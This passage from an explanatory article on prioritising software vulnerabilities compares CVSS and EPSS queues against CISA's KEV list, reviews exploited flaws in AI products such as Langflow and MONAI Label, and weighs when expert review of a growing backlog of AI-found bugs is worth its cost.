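Researchers disagree on whether to combine the scores. Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging them could amplify noise, and prefer that organisations add their own information about which systems matter. Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a proprietary score on a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. They also found that the scores disagreed strongly, but they suggest a composite score. Several of them work for Lockheed Martin, which owns the proprietary score. Averaging a CVSS score with an EPSS probability makes little sense, since the result measures neither severity nor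 likelihood. A team needs both to judge risk, but a decision tree can use them without averaging.

### The same budget for both scores

Comparing CVSS and EPSS by their top bins is unfair, because one rule selects hundreds of flaws and the other only a handful. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) instead used each system to select 5% of the flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, then checked which of the selected flaws entered KEV in the next 180 days.

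| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places in each queue | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the CVSS queue | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, in the EPSS queue | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, in neither queue | 21 | 6 |

EPSS did much better on the 2025 flaws. A random 5% would have contained about two of the 40. The 2026 result is too close to call. Neither test used version 5 of EPSS.

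The CVSS queues depended heavily on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but the queue had only 1,678 places left for them. The researchers took the earliest published first. Other choices would have put between 3 and 9 of the exploited flaws in the queue, still fewer than EPSS found. For the 2026 group the range was 1 to 5, so a different tie-break could have put CVSS ahead of EPSS or behind it. A team that works through its Criticals in the order its software lists them is also breaking ties, probably by a rule it didn't choose.

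The CVSS results also depended on who supplied the scores. Most came from organisations other than NVD staff. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored those scores, the CVSS queue for 2025 contained one exploited flaw instead of five. The flaw CVE-2025-68613 was in both queues a week after publication, with a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS estimate of 3.5%. By day 30, an NVD score of 8.8 had replaced the 9.9 and the flaw had dropped out of the CVSS queue, but its EPSS estimate had risen to 64%. It entered KEV in March 2026.

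Neither score can help with flaws that attackers exploit immediately. The study excluded 92 of the 2025 flaws because they had entered KEV by day 30, more than twice as many as entered in the following 180 days. Of the 132 flaws in the two groups together, 70 were in KEV within a week of publication. A team that reviews its queue once a month would usually have reached those too late, however well it sorted the queue.

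### AI products that attackers have exploited

Several flaws in AI products entered KEV in 2026, and those with known grades were all Critical. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a framework for building AI agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure, and CISA added it to KEV on 25 March (SC Media, *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*). CISA added a second Langflow flaw, with a CVSS score of 9.8, in August (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*). In September it added flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents their exploitation as part of a growing number of attacks on AI infrastructure.

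Attackers' AI agents took 11 minutes to find a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for preparing medical images for AI, according to Amazon's account in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). It was a zero-day, meaning that attackers used it before a fix existed, so defenders had no published grade to act on. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) gives its score as 9.8. CISA added it to KEV on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to repair it.

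These flaws had a severe CVSS score of 9.8, but thousands of others have the same score, so the score alone wouldn't have put them at the front of a repair queue. To prioritize them, a team would also have needed to know that the product was exposed to the internet or that attacks had begun.

The second Langflow flaw and the MONAI Label flaw are also conventional flaws of the kind CVSS was designed for. Without logging in, an attacker can use the Langflow flaw to run code and the MONAI Label flaw to write files where they don't belong. None of the reported details concern prompt injection, so these cases don't show how well anyone grades attacks like the one on the email assistant.

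Prompt injection may be missing from KEV for reasons other than a lack of attacks. KEV lists only flaws with CVEs, and companies such as OpenAI generally don't assign CVEs to flaws on their own servers. Hellsten and colleagues add that a dangerous flaw can be left out because it has no patch or because the vendor hasn't acknowledged it. If a stranger stole files through an AI assistant and the company quietly fixed the flaw, the attack would probably never appear in KEV.

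### A queue of 31,590 unreviewed findings

AI models also lengthen the queue by finding flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
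| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Outside firms more than tripled the number of findings they had reviewed, but the unreviewed pile still grew from 21,119 to 31,590. Between the two dates, the models added about 91 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27. If the models stopped today, the firms would need more than three years to finish at that rate. (The comparison is rough, because the November totals may cover more models.)

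Anthropic has sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. This shortens the queue for outside review but adds to the maintainers' backlog, since they have to find the false alarms themselves. Maintainers had patched only 12% of all reported findings by November, though patches lag behind reports.

EPSS and KEV don't help with the unreviewed findings, because they cover published CVEs and these findings aren't public. Most have only the model's own severity estimate. That estimate usually matches the reviewers' grades but is least reliable for Criticals, so a team that started with the findings the model rated Critical would spend some of its best reviewers' time on flaws that belong lower in the repair order.

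### When an expert's time is worth it

With a backlog like this, a cheap rubric has to do most of the sorting, whether a person or a model fills it in. An expert should look at a case if the review is likely to save more than it costs:

chance that the expert changes the action × cost of the wrong action > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $200 and has a 5% chance of changing what the team does. If the wrong action would cost $10,000 on average, the review saves an expected $500 and is worth doing. For a bug that briefly crashes a settings page, where a mistake might cost $1,000, it saves only $50. In practice these numbers are guesses, but even rough guesses show that a doubtful grade justifies a review only if the doubt affects what the team does next.

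A decision tree makes it easier than a score does to see which judgments can change the order of repair. For EchoLeak, deciding whether the technical impact was partial or total would not have changed the outcome under CISA's 2022 tree. A brief conversation with someone who knew how much the organisation depended on Copilot could have changed it from Track to Attend. Under the 2026 rules, the time would be better spent on deciding whether the assistant counts as publicly exposed.

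If a flaw lets anyone take over an internet-facing server without logging in, the team should repair or disconnect the server based on the rubric's result, without waiting for an expert, and discuss the exact grade afterwards. Langflow's users had less than a day to act. Grading isn't worth the time if the repair is an automatic update that takes less time than the assessment and is unlikely to break anything.

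Experts are more useful for AI agents whose danger depends on facts the rubric doesn't record, such as what customers keep in a connected file store. A factor score may not separate these cases, since AIVSS rates nearly every unmitigated flaw in a highly capable agent as High or Critical. A team with one such agent and forty open reports will have to rank the reports another way, perhaps by what data each attack exposes and whether anyone can undo the damage.

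A team that reviews only the cases its rubric ranks highly will miss the serious flaws ranked too low. It can check for these by having experts regrade a random sample from the bottom of the queue. If 1% of the flaws rated Low were really Critical, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. Among 10,000 flaws rated Low, that 1% would be 100 unreviewed Critical flaws.
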